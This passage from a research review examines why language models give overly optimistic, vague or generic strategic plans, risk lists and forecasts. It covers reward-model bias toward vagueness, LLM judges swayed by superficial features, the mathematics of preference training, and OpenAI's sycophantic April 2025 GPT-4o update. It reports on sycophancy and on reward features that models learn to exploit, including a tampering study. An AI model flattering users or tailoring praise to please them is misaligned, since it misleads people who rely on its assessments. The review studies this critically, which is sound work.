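| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

The last two columns differ because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the average. Fable's bias is small, but with an error of its typical size, a task forecast to take 15 minutes would take either 6 minutes or 39.

These results don't show that the dates in a strategic plan will be too late. How long it takes to hire two anaesthetists depends on people, and neither paper compared models' estimates of human work with how long the work took. Models do at least distinguish human work from their own. In a preliminary AgentTime test, an earlier version of Fable estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would for the same task, and Sol estimated about three times as long.

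Models tend to be too optimistic about other resources. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. In the first three, the budget was the model's own computation or number of steps, and in the warehouse it was money, weeks and storage space. Part-way through each task, the model had to estimate how much more it would need or say that it could no longer finish. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the estimates were too low more often than too high.

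The models also recognised failure late. On tasks that eventually failed, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and their warnings came mainly in the last fifth. Still, stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the computation used on failed tasks, while reducing the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For planning, this supports writing down the trigger in advance, such as five resignations by 30 June, instead of asking a model along the way whether the plan can still succeed.

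High time estimates are not a sign of general caution, because a model can overestimate how long a task will take and still be too confident of finishing it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated how many of 1,140 short programming tasks it would solve.

### Are the risks specific?

The largest collection of model-written risks concerns AI agents at work. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations, such as a nurse diagnosing acute conditions. They had gpt-4o-mini describe up to five ways using an AI agent for each task could go wrong, which produced 8,356 risk scenarios. To discourage generic answers, they included a framework of possible causes in the prompt and required the model to link each risk to one of them.

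La Malfa and colleagues recruited 45 workers from ten occupations, and each worker rated ten scenarios about their own job. Workers in the same job rated the same ten, so there were 450 sets of ratings for 100 different scenarios, though the paper describes this as 450 scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scenarios averaged 4.03 for plausibility, 3.94 for connection to the task, 3.62 for being actionable, and only 2.96 for originality.

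The workers mostly recognised the risks as real but did not find them especially original. That may be good enough for a risk assessment, since a familiar risk can still close a hospital. But generic risks easily seem plausible. "The agent may misread a patient's data" is plausible in every hospital, but it doesn't identify which data a particular hospital should worry about.

A second study, *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), compared risks identified by a model with risks identified by people. It used the Futures Wheel, a method in which participants list the consequences of a new technology, then the consequences of those, and so on. GPT-4.1 mini played six participants with attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. The technologies were a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot"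 that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. Experts rated risks from the simulated and human participants on the same scales, without knowing which were which.

For the toy, the experts rated the simulated participants' risks as less specific than those from people working without AI (3.02 compared with 3.54 out of 5). Risks from a third group, who had the option of AI help, also averaged 3.02. For the griefbot, the simulated participants' risks were about as specific as those from people working without AI (2.82 compared with 2.91), and scored higher for detail and usefulness. How generic the model's risks seem therefore depends on the subject. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to imagine the effects of unfamiliar technologies.

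The published lists show what a low score for specificity can mean. All four name overburdened health services as a risk, though one list is for a soft toy and another is for a product that arranges deaths. One risk listed for the toy is that trust in educational institutions collapses, leading to fragmented education markets. By contrast, a specialist the researchers interviewed asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was harming them, and whether the school or the police would find out. A manufacturer could test for that problem before selling the toy.

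Seven specialists reviewed the risks for the three less established technologies. They called the lists broad and said some of the risks were new to them, but dismissed others as too vague or not plausibly caused by the product. One said of data breaches, "it's anything with AI".

### Are any risks played down?

Neither study suggests that models make risks sound generally mild. La Malfa and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini label each scenario as minimal, limited, high or critical. From the published shares for each category, about 61% of the scenarios were high or critical, and almost none were minimal. Fröhling and colleagues found in a pilot that, without the assigned attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks and not benefits. Experts also rated the simulated participants' risks as more severe than those from people working alone, by 3.69 to 3.44 for the toy and 3.68 to 3.40 for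 the griefbot. (One sentence in the paper has this the other way round, but the averages are clear.)

These results give little reason to expect candid risks in an ordinary plan. La Malfa and colleagues asked only for risks. Fröhling and colleagues asked for consequences, but their definition of an important consequence came from EU rules on AI risk and mentioned effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. A hospital director who asks for a growth strategy gives the model no such hint to discuss risks. To find out whether a model plays down risks in such a strategy, researchers could ask it for the strategy and, separately, for the strategy's risks, then count how many of the serious risks appear in both answers.

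gpt-4o-mini may still have rated some risks too low. It rated the risk that agents gradually erode workers' skills, including their ability to notice the agents' mistakes, as "limited" in 79% of cases and hardly ever as "critical". "Limited" could be right for someone who writes newsletters and wrong for a nurse who stops questioning the doses an agent recommends. The workers didn't rate severity, so nobody has checked these labels.

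Wording can also make a serious risk sound like an administrative one. Fröhling and colleagues observe that their simulated participants favoured managerial phrases, such as "compliance costs" and "regulatory fragmentation". For the assisted-dying app, the model listed reduced competition and innovation as a risk, while an expert working without AI wrote that people who should not die might end up using the app. The model's list was more detached in tone, but it did also mention widespread loss of life.

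Leaving a risk out is more serious than misrating it, because readers can't correct the rating of a risk that isn't listed. La Malfa and colleagues compared their scenarios with 222 real incidents and 11 failures from another study. The real cases required a category for geopolitical and security risks, but none of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it. This may be partly because each prompt covered only one job task. Still, a hospital using the same method could list thousands of risks without including the theft of its patient records by a hostile government.

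Human participants also miss risks. In the foresight study, neither the simulated participants nor the ordinary human ones mentioned environmental damage, but two of the specialists warned that widespread use of the toy could add to electronic waste.

### Measuring a whole document

A score such as Skew needs a pair of probabilities, which most plans don't contain. Three other methods work on whole documents.

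Researchers can test whether a plan is generic by asking a model for a plan for one hospital, then changing the hospital's name, size, finances and main problem and asking again. They should compare only the recommendations, because a model can mention a hospital's details in every paragraph and still give standard advice. They also need to run the original request twice, because models rarely give exactly the same answer. For example, if 11 of a plan's 12 recommendations reappear when the original request is repeated, and nine reappear for the second hospital, the new details changed only about two recommendations.

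As with the company pairs in the previous section, the swap must call for different advice. For example, a pair might include one hospital that can't recruit nurses and another that has too many.

Researchers can measure both concreteness and accuracy by listing every claim in a document that could later be marked true or false, then checking those claims against events. "The hospital will perform more than 900 joint replacements in 2028" qualifies, but "Demand for surgery will grow" doesn't, because it has no date or amount. The share of claims that qualify measures how falsifiable the document is, and the share of those that prove true measures its accuracy. Researchers also need to compare the results with a simple forecast, such as one that repeats last year's figure, because a document could score well by predicting only things that were almost certain to happen.

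Experts who don't know who or what wrote a plan can judge things that a count can't, such as whether $240,000 is enough. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts each rated five anonymous proposals from their own field. They judged feasibility by asking whether a typical PhD-level researcher could do the work in one or two months. That question is much clearer than whether a plan is "realistic". Reviewers of a hospital plan could ask whether a named department could carry it out with its current staff by the date given. But experts' ratings are still opinions about a document. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the first reviewers were experts too, and their ratings were weak predictors of how the projects would turn out.

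### How an LLM judge can mislead

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output. La Malfa and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate all 8,356 scenarios on the same scales the workers used.

| Quality | Workers | LLM judge | Judge minus workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 | +0.78 |
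| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 | +0.66 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 | −0.32 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 | −0.25 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 | −1.16 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 | −1.72 |

The judge rated the risks as almost perfectly plausible and completely familiar, while the workers rated them as fairly plausible and moderately original. No single correction would fix this, because the judge was more generous on some qualities and harsher on others. The workers rated only 100 of the scenarios, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain differences of more than a point.

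The workers may be wrong about originality. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the judge recognised patterns from its training data, whereas a worker may never have read about the risks of AI agents. A worker who sees ten scenarios also can't tell that a model has written nearly the same thing for 200 other jobs. The judge's harsh score could be more accurate for detecting generic text, which is another reason to measure repetition directly by swapping the organisation.

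Comparing two judges' scores does little to validate them. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-4o re-rate 370 of the scenarios, and it rarely gave the same score out of five as the original judge. When the researchers grouped the scores into positive, neutral and negative, the two models agreed on plausibility 98.9% of the time, but nearly all the scores were positive. If two judges each rated a random 99% of scenarios positive and the rest negative, they would agree about 98% of the time by chance (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.98).

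An LLM judge needs to be checked against human ratings separately for each quality it rates. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that the reliability of LLM judges varies a good deal between tasks, and that model-written reviews of research papers overemphasize technical validity and give too little weight to novelty. Before relying on its judges, *Idea2Plan* compared them with human annotations on 30 plans.

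The checklist may be easier to automate than a rating for "actionability", because its items are factual, such as whether a paragraph contains a date. Researchers could test this by having people and an automated judge fill in the six parts for the same hundred plans. Even if the judge found every date, someone who knows the local job market would still have to assess whether, for example, two anaesthetists could start by the date in a plan.

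## How does preference training favour upbeat and vague answers?

Preference training can turn a slight preference for upbeat or vague answers into a strong habit, and the mathematics is simple. It is less certain that raters and reward models have this slight preference. In a 2025 experiment, reward models chose vague answers much more often than people did, but only on questions about language research. Highly rated answers were more positive than poorly rated ones in two large datasets, while a third showed hardly any difference. A direct test would require training a model on comparisons of strategic plans, which nobody appears to have done.

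### What the training text can explain

People use more happy words than sad ones, and a base model learns from what people write. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate how each of about 100,000 words made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), and gathered 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above the neutral 5, and rare words were almost as positive as common ones. The psychologists Boucher and Osgood had proposed this positive bias in 1969 and called it the Pollyanna hypothesis.

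A base model that imitates this text will also use more happy words than sad ones. But that can't explain why a model's text would be more positive than people's, because people also use more happy words. People's film synopses had unhappy endings far more often than GPT-4's, even though people wrote them in the same positive-leaning language. Dodds and colleagues also stress that individual texts need not be positive. By their word ratings, *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* both end unhappily.

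The subjects people write about may distort a model's picture of the world more than the words they use. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compares how often books mention various occupations with how many people work in them. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workers but 52.2% of the mentions. Farm workers and people in elementary jobs make up 40.2% of workers but only 1.7% of mentions. When eight models invented characters for a simulated conversation, between 27% and 62% of each model's characters were professionals. Post-training may have contributed to that. But if management writing similarly reports more successful expansions than failed ones, a base model could overrate a hospital expansion's chances of success even before preference training.

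Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models, including one base model, to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine models with post-training rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people rate the two about equally in the same task. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the same asymmetry, with a typical rating of +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, though Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary. The asymmetry also depended on the format, as the two models that rated all the outcomes in a single request no longer favoured gains.

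### How a small advantage grows

In the usual form of preference training, developers reward a model for high-scoring answers but penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β allows large changes.

Suppose a share p of the starting model's answers to the hospital director are upbeat, and that upbeat answers score Δ points higher than the others. Training changes the upbeat share to q. This adds Δ × q to the average reward, while the penalty is

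β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. As q rises, the reward grows at a constant rate of Δ. The penalty grows at a rate of β × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))], which is zero at the start and keeps increasing. The best q is the point where the two rates are equal, which gives

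q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(Δ/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of an upbeat answer by exp(Δ/β). Similarly, it multiplies each individual answer's probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

If half of the answers are upbeat to begin with and these score 0.2 higher, the result depends on β as follows.

| 1/β | Odds of an upbeat answer multiply by | Upbeat share after training |
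| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 20 | 54.6 | 98% |

An advantage of 0.2 is small. Developers usually fit reward models so that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the answers' scores. With a gap of 0.2, raters choose the upbeat answer 55% of the time. The trained model would also be upbeat 55% of the time at 1/β = 1, but nearly always at 1/β = 20, even though raters chose the other answer 45% of the time.

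The calculation assumes that every upbeat answer has the same advantage. When scores vary, an upbeat tone becomes more common if upbeat answers have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than other answers. That average gives extra weight to the best answers, so a feature can spread even if answers with it usually score worse. Suppose all sober answers score 0, while 90% of upbeat answers score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.6. Upbeat answers then score slightly worse on average, at −0.03. But at 1/β = 5, training would raise their share from 50% to 72%, and about four-fifths of the upbeat answers would be ones that score 0.6.

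Preference training can make a feature more common even if raters don't like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Another model, acting as the rater, chose those answers for their quality, and preference training then raised the share of answers containing the word from about 19% to 100%. If a model's most fluent and complete plans are also its most upbeat, raters who choose plans only for fluency and completeness could make the model more upbeat.

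### The proof for sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result and apply it to models that agree with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training. Their first theorem covers any feature that researchers can score:

change in the feature = Cov(feature, exp(reward/β)) / average of exp(reward/β)

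Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. The paper uses β for what is 1/β here. In the first example, with a reward of 0.2 for upbeat answers and 0 for the rest, the covariance at 1/β = 5 is 0.43 and the average is 1.86. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.23, which matches the rise from 50% to 73%.

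For sycophancy to grow, the starting model must sometimes agree with the user's false belief and sometimes correct it. If the model is so reliably correct that it almost never agrees, training has little to amplify. The answers that agree must also have a higher average exp(reward/β) than the answers that correct. When training is weak, this means they must have a higher average reward, a difference Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap.

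They trace that gap to the raters' choices between an answer that agrees and one that corrects. A few firm rejections can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in most of these pairs, because the reward model also learns from how strongly raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of the comparisons. On the log-odds scale a reward model uses, the nine mild wins are worth +0.41 each and the heavy loss −4.60, so the average is about −0.1 and weak training would reduce agreement.

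Raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake, but these explanations are conjecture. Shapira and colleagues expect the effect of shared mistakes to be strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, as when a hospital director clicks a thumbs-up button under an assessment of her own plan. OpenAI similarly attributed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 to giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

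Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and several public reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but training on them would still reward an assistant for agreeing with many mistaken users.

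The gap also predicted the effect of a simpler kind of selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. Picking from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full preference training than before.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy at its original level. If agreeing answers all score exactly 0.2 more than corrections, the penalty is 0.2. They also prove that, of all models that meet this condition, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce. They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

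A penalty on upbeat plans would be harder to design than one on agreeing with a user's factual errors. A developer who knows that the user is wrong only needs to detect agreement, but nobody knows whether an 80% chance of success is too high for the hospital's surgical unit. Penalising every favourable forecast would also penalise the correct ones, and a model could avoid the penalty by adopting a gloomy tone.

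### Do reward models favour vague answers?

The proof does not show which features reward models favour. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They collected 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting can also change other things about an answer, and both versions have been rewritten.

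For vagueness, the instructions were to cover many aspects of the topic without enough detail on any of them. In one example, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", among other general benefits. The hospital's upbeat plan in the first section is vague in the same way.

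Four reward models scored both versions, and three people judged each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often a reward model's preference differed from the majority human judgement, which they call miscalibration. It averaged 39.4% over the five features and was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, so on those two features the reward models predicted people's preferences no better than chance. They scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, much more often than people preferred it. They scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the version with more jargon higher 48% of the time, compared with 21%.

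This is the best evidence that preference training could reward vagueness, because the researchers changed the answers deliberately instead of looking for patterns in existing ones. But the questions about vagueness concerned research on language processing, and the three judges for those questions were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. The instructions also combined vagueness with breadth, so a reward model that adds points for each topic mentioned would score the vague version higher without rewarding vagueness itself. But the effect on people who rely on the resulting assistant might be much the same.

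The source of the preference is less clear. All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of comparisons, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. By the formula above, a 65.5% preference would take lists from half of all answers to 96% at 1/β = 5. Vagueness correlated with raters' choices about as strongly in these comparisons as in the experiment, where people favoured vague answers much less than the reward models did. So the reward models' preference for vagueness doesn't seem to come simply from the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements lose fewer comparisons because they are harder to prove wrong, but they did not test this.

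They repaired the reward models using the same kind of rewriting. They found training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. For vagueness, they used 1,000 new pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column.

| Feature | How often reward models chose the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
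| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, but the other three changes in disagreement could be noise. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed, so the repair did little harm to overall performance. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use the repaired reward models to train an assistant, so it is unknown whether its answers would become more specific.

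Other researchers worry about the opposite error, in which a reward model favours concreteness for its own sake. Such a model might give extra credit for a precise budget that the assistant had made up. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on a benchmark that treats concreteness as a superficial quality, along with length, sentiment and sycophancy. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which presents the benchmark, found that superficial features of various kinds badly swayed most of the judges it tested, including strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two errors can coexist, since a plan could gain points for touching on ten topics and more for attaching an invented figure to one of them.

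Replacing human raters with a model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or models might avoid raters' biases. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The four reward models chose it less often than people did. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar problem with written rules. Google's Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper's fix is to forbid positive weights for behaviours the developer considers undesirable.

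### Do raters favour upbeat answers?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, but upbeat tone was not one of them. Sycophancy is not a measure of upbeat tone, because a sycophantic answer may be pessimistic. The evidence on tone comes mostly from existing ratings.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* examines two datasets of rated answers, PRISM and UltraFeedback. The researchers counted an answer as preferred if its rating was above the midpoint of the scale, and measured sentiment with a program that scores the emotional tone of words. In both datasets, preferred answers were more positive than the rest, and the gap was larger in PRISM. The difference was statistically significant, but with about 137,000 answers in one dataset and 512,000 in the other, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

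The comparison also mixes answers to different requests. An assistant's answer about holiday plans will use happier words than its answer about a funeral, and it may get higher ratings for reasons unrelated to tone. Bad answers could also lower the sentiment of the lower-rated group, for instance if they contain apologies and refusals. UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, so only PRISM is evidence about people.

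A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same request. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied about 169,000 such pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. The preferred and rejected answers barely differed in sentiment, and sentiment was almost no help in telling them apart. In one pair, a user says they feel much better when drunk. The rejected answer begins, "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake", while the preferred one suggests deep breaths or mindfulness. Many of the dataset's conversations involve harmful requests of this kind, where cheerfulness is out of place, so a similar comparison of business plans might give a different result.

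Reward models can also score negative answers higher when the question calls for them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Positive words scored higher than negative ones, but negative words scored higher when the question was about the worst thing ever. This rules out a simple bonus for positive words, at least when the question makes clear which tone fits.

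The social-simulation paper also compares recorded chats between pairs of people with 4,400 conversations that eight models held in simulated groups. The models were more positive than the people and used fewer words of disagreement and negation. In tests with one model, conversations became more positive as groups grew beyond five members. An organisation that has several AI agents discuss its strategy might therefore hear fewer objections than from a human committee.

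Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six. On one of the two sets of human chats, o3's tone did not differ significantly from people's. The researchers suggest that reasoning may counteract a model's tendency to please, but these two models also differ from the others in training data and methods. A better test would compare one model with its reasoning switched on and off. The researchers describe the link between preference data and the models' tone as correlational.

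### Why familiar answers may win

Preference training might make advice generic even if raters had no view on tone or vagueness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would still score conventional answers higher, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct this.

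Raters' liking for the familiar could make strategic advice uniform, even if no rater finds "differentiation" a pleasant word. Suppose a base model recommends differentiation to 75% of companies and low prices to 25%, odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that raters' liking for the familiar adds 0.2 × ln(probability) to an answer's reward. The formula for reward and probability multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β), which raises the odds to the power 1 + 0.2/β. At 1/β = 5, the odds become 3², or 9 to 1, so the model would recommend differentiation 90% of the time. At 1/β = 20, it would do so 99.6% of the time.

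Reward models also seem to favour familiar words. Christian and colleagues found that more common words tended to score higher. This held for some of the reward models after the researchers allowed for the possibility that common words are more positive, and for eight of the ten when the question was about the worst thing ever. They suspect that the reward models inherit this preference from the base models used to build them.

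*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which training on example answers preserved variety, but direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, then reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all of a model's answers meant the same thing.

Preference training isn't the only possible cause. The same paper cites an investigation that traced one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A developer's example plans could create stock advice in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* adds that some families of models lose more variety while learning from examples than during preference training, and that some models end up more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

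### From reward models to strategic plans

No study traces a preference for upbeat or vague plans from raters' choices to a finished assistant. The claim that training amplifies such a preference rests on a theorem that assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. Experiments on sycophancy agree with the theorem's predictions. There is experimental evidence that reward models favour vague answers, but nobody has shown that this makes assistants vaguer. The evidence that raters prefer an upbeat tone is weaker, because it consists of correlations that disagree with one another.

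Post-training as a whole doesn't always make models more cheerful. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) had the base and chat versions of three models continue the same partly written answers, and found that post-training amplified distressed language in Gemma. On OptimismBench, post-training moved Skew in opposite directions in the Qwen and Llama families. Results can differ in this way because preference training amplifies whatever scores well, and developers reward different things.

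Researchers could test whether preference training makes strategic plans more upbeat. They could ask hospital managers to compare pairs of plans, then train two copies of one model. The first copy would learn from all the comparisons, and the second from a balanced selection in which managers chose the more upbeat plan exactly half the time. If only the first copy became more upbeat, the cause would be the managers' tendency to choose upbeat plans. The same design would work for vagueness.

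Plans may be more vulnerable than the factual questions in the sycophancy experiments. A mistake in a factual answer can lower its score, and the reward models in those experiments preferred the correction in most cases. But a manager who rates a plan in 2026 can't know whether surgery will double by 2030, so an inflated forecast may not lower the plan's score. However, managers do know what a usable plan looks like. If they reliably chose plans that named a person, a date and a budget, the same training would make plans more concrete.

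## Is the bias sycophancy, or an optimism that developers asked for?

The bias probably comes from both, and from models picking up the tone of the prompt. Sycophancy was behind a well-known failure at OpenAI in April 2025. In its guidelines that year, OpenAI told its assistant to be "generally hopeful and positive". A small study found that models match the emotions in people's questions. How much each cause contributes to an upbeat plan is unknown. The guidelines can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4 wrote overly happy endings before they existed, and some other companies' models are also more positive than people.

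### Three explanations and a test

Suppose the hospital director shows an assistant her plan for a new surgical unit, and the assistant calls the plan excellent when experts would call it average. The assistant may be praising the plan because it is hers, which is sycophancy. It may be copying the enthusiasm of her message, which is mirroring. Or it may have a fixed tendency to be positive and would have praised anybody's plan.

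Everyday conversations rarely distinguish these explanations, because people mostly show an assistant their own plans and tend to be hopeful about them. A simple formula shows the problem:

excess praise = a + b × (tone of the message) + c × (what the user hopes)

The user's tone runs from −1 (gloomy) to +1 (cheerful), and their hope runs from −1 (they want the plan to fail) to +1 (they want it to succeed). The model's fixed disposition is a, the strength of its mirroring is b, and the strength of its sycophancy is c. A cheerful director who asks about her own plan gets an answer with a positivity of a + b + c, and the answer doesn't show which of the three is large.

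Researchers can separate the explanations by presenting the same plan as the user's own, a stranger's and a rival's, each time in a neutral tone. A fourth version repeats the stranger's plan and changes only the tone, with the user first mentioning a dreadful week. The table gives invented scores out of ten for a plan that experts would give a 5. The scores assume that only one explanation is true and that its number in the formula is 2.

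| Explanation | User's own plan | Stranger's plan | Rival's plan | Stranger's plan, after a dreadful week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mirroring | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed disposition | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The rival should be a colleague who wants the same budget rather than another hospital, because the plan might deserve a different score at a hospital with different staff and finances. The test also needs the experts' score. Sycophancy and mirroring appear as differences between columns, but if a model gives every version a 7, it could be too positive or the plan could deserve a 7.

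The director's remedy depends on the cause. She can avoid sycophancy by presenting the plan as a colleague's, and mirroring by writing neutrally, but neither would help if the model has a fixed disposition toward optimism.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that adding a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI also pointed out that its guidelines explicitly discourage sycophancy.

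So OpenAI had not asked for this optimism. Its written rules conflicted with its training signal, and the model followed the training signal. This fits the previous section's formal account, in which training amplifies whatever scores well.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether a model's praise depends on whose plan it is. Nobody tested the faulty version by attributing the same plan to different people, and a model that had learned to praise everything would also have received many thumbs-ups from people asking about their own ideas. OptimismBench's perspective test doesn't settle the question either, because it didn't indicate what the user hoped to hear.

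### Matching the user's tone

In May 2025, Tai, Chen and colleagues presented evidence for mirroring in a psychology conference poster, *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*. They examined the emotions in popular questions and in three language models' answers. People were positively biased about events in their own future, and the models' answers matched the emotional tone of the prompts. The researchers suggest that this matching may reinforce unrealistic optimism.

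If that is right, a model could give people overly hopeful answers without having its own bias toward optimism or pessimism. A director who asks how her new unit will transform care would get an optimistic answer, and one who asks whether it will bankrupt the hospital would get a pessimistic one. Most people planning something they want to do ask questions more like the first.

The poster's title claims more than its abstract supports. Tai and colleagues found that people's questions were biased and that the models' answers matched that bias. But reinforcement would mean that people became more optimistic after reading those answers, and the abstract doesn't report measuring this. The samples were also small (60 for the human bias and 300 for the matching), and the abstract doesn't give either effect size.

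Matching the prompt's tone doesn't rule out a fixed disposition either. In the formula, matching means that b is above zero, while the disposition is a. A model could give gloomier answers to gloomier messages and still be two points too positive every time. The earlier finding that models amplify a prompt's tone in creative writing but soften it in finance suggests that b also depends on the type of document.

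OpenAI has asked for some mirroring of users' moods. In one example in its guidelines, a user announces with many exclamation marks that law schools have accepted them. OpenAI approves of a reply that shares the excitement and marks down one that offers congratulations but adds that law school is a lot of work. This is sensible when somebody has good news. But a director who writes "the board approved my expansion!!!" may have good news and also be about to spend several million dollars, and a model that has learned from the law-school example might put off mentioning the shortage of anaesthetists.

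### Optimism with nobody to please

Some results in earlier sections are hard to explain as sycophancy or mirroring. GPT-4 wrote overly happy film synopses from the same opening situations as the human writers, and no user had a plan to defend. GPT-4o's forecasts of stock returns were too high even though the companies were unnamed and nobody in the prompt owned the shares.

These results are consistent with a fixed disposition that affects only some of what a model writes. Models gave gloomier answers than people did on the questionnaire about whether the world is good and safe.

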